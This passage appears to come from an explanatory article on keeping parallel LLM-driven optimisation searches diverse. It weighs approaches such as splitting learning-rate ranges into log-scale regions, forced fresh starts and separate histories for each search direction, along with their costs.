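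One of the weaker methods included the same three representative ideas to avoid in every request. It increased the spread across kinds of idea by less than half as much as the five directions did. An LLM optimiser's prompt is somewhat similar, since the model bases each new proposal on one shared list of earlier trials.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test numerical searches, where it may be harder to keep parallel searches apart. Li's three parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6 converged even when told to search in different directions. Software could enforce the separation by assigning each copy its own part of the range. For example, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 could be divided into five equal parts on a logarithmic scale, each spanning a factor of about 6.3.

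Enforced separation would slow early progress, because four of every five trials would fall outside the part that contains the best value. It also becomes impractical with more hyperparameters, since dividing three of them into five parts each gives 125 regions, which is more than the number of trials in many searches. LLMZERO's forced fresh starts are a less demanding version, because they only require some runs to begin again. Keeping a separate history for each direction would stop a good score in one from influencing trials in the others, but the model would have only a fifth of the results to learn from in each direction.
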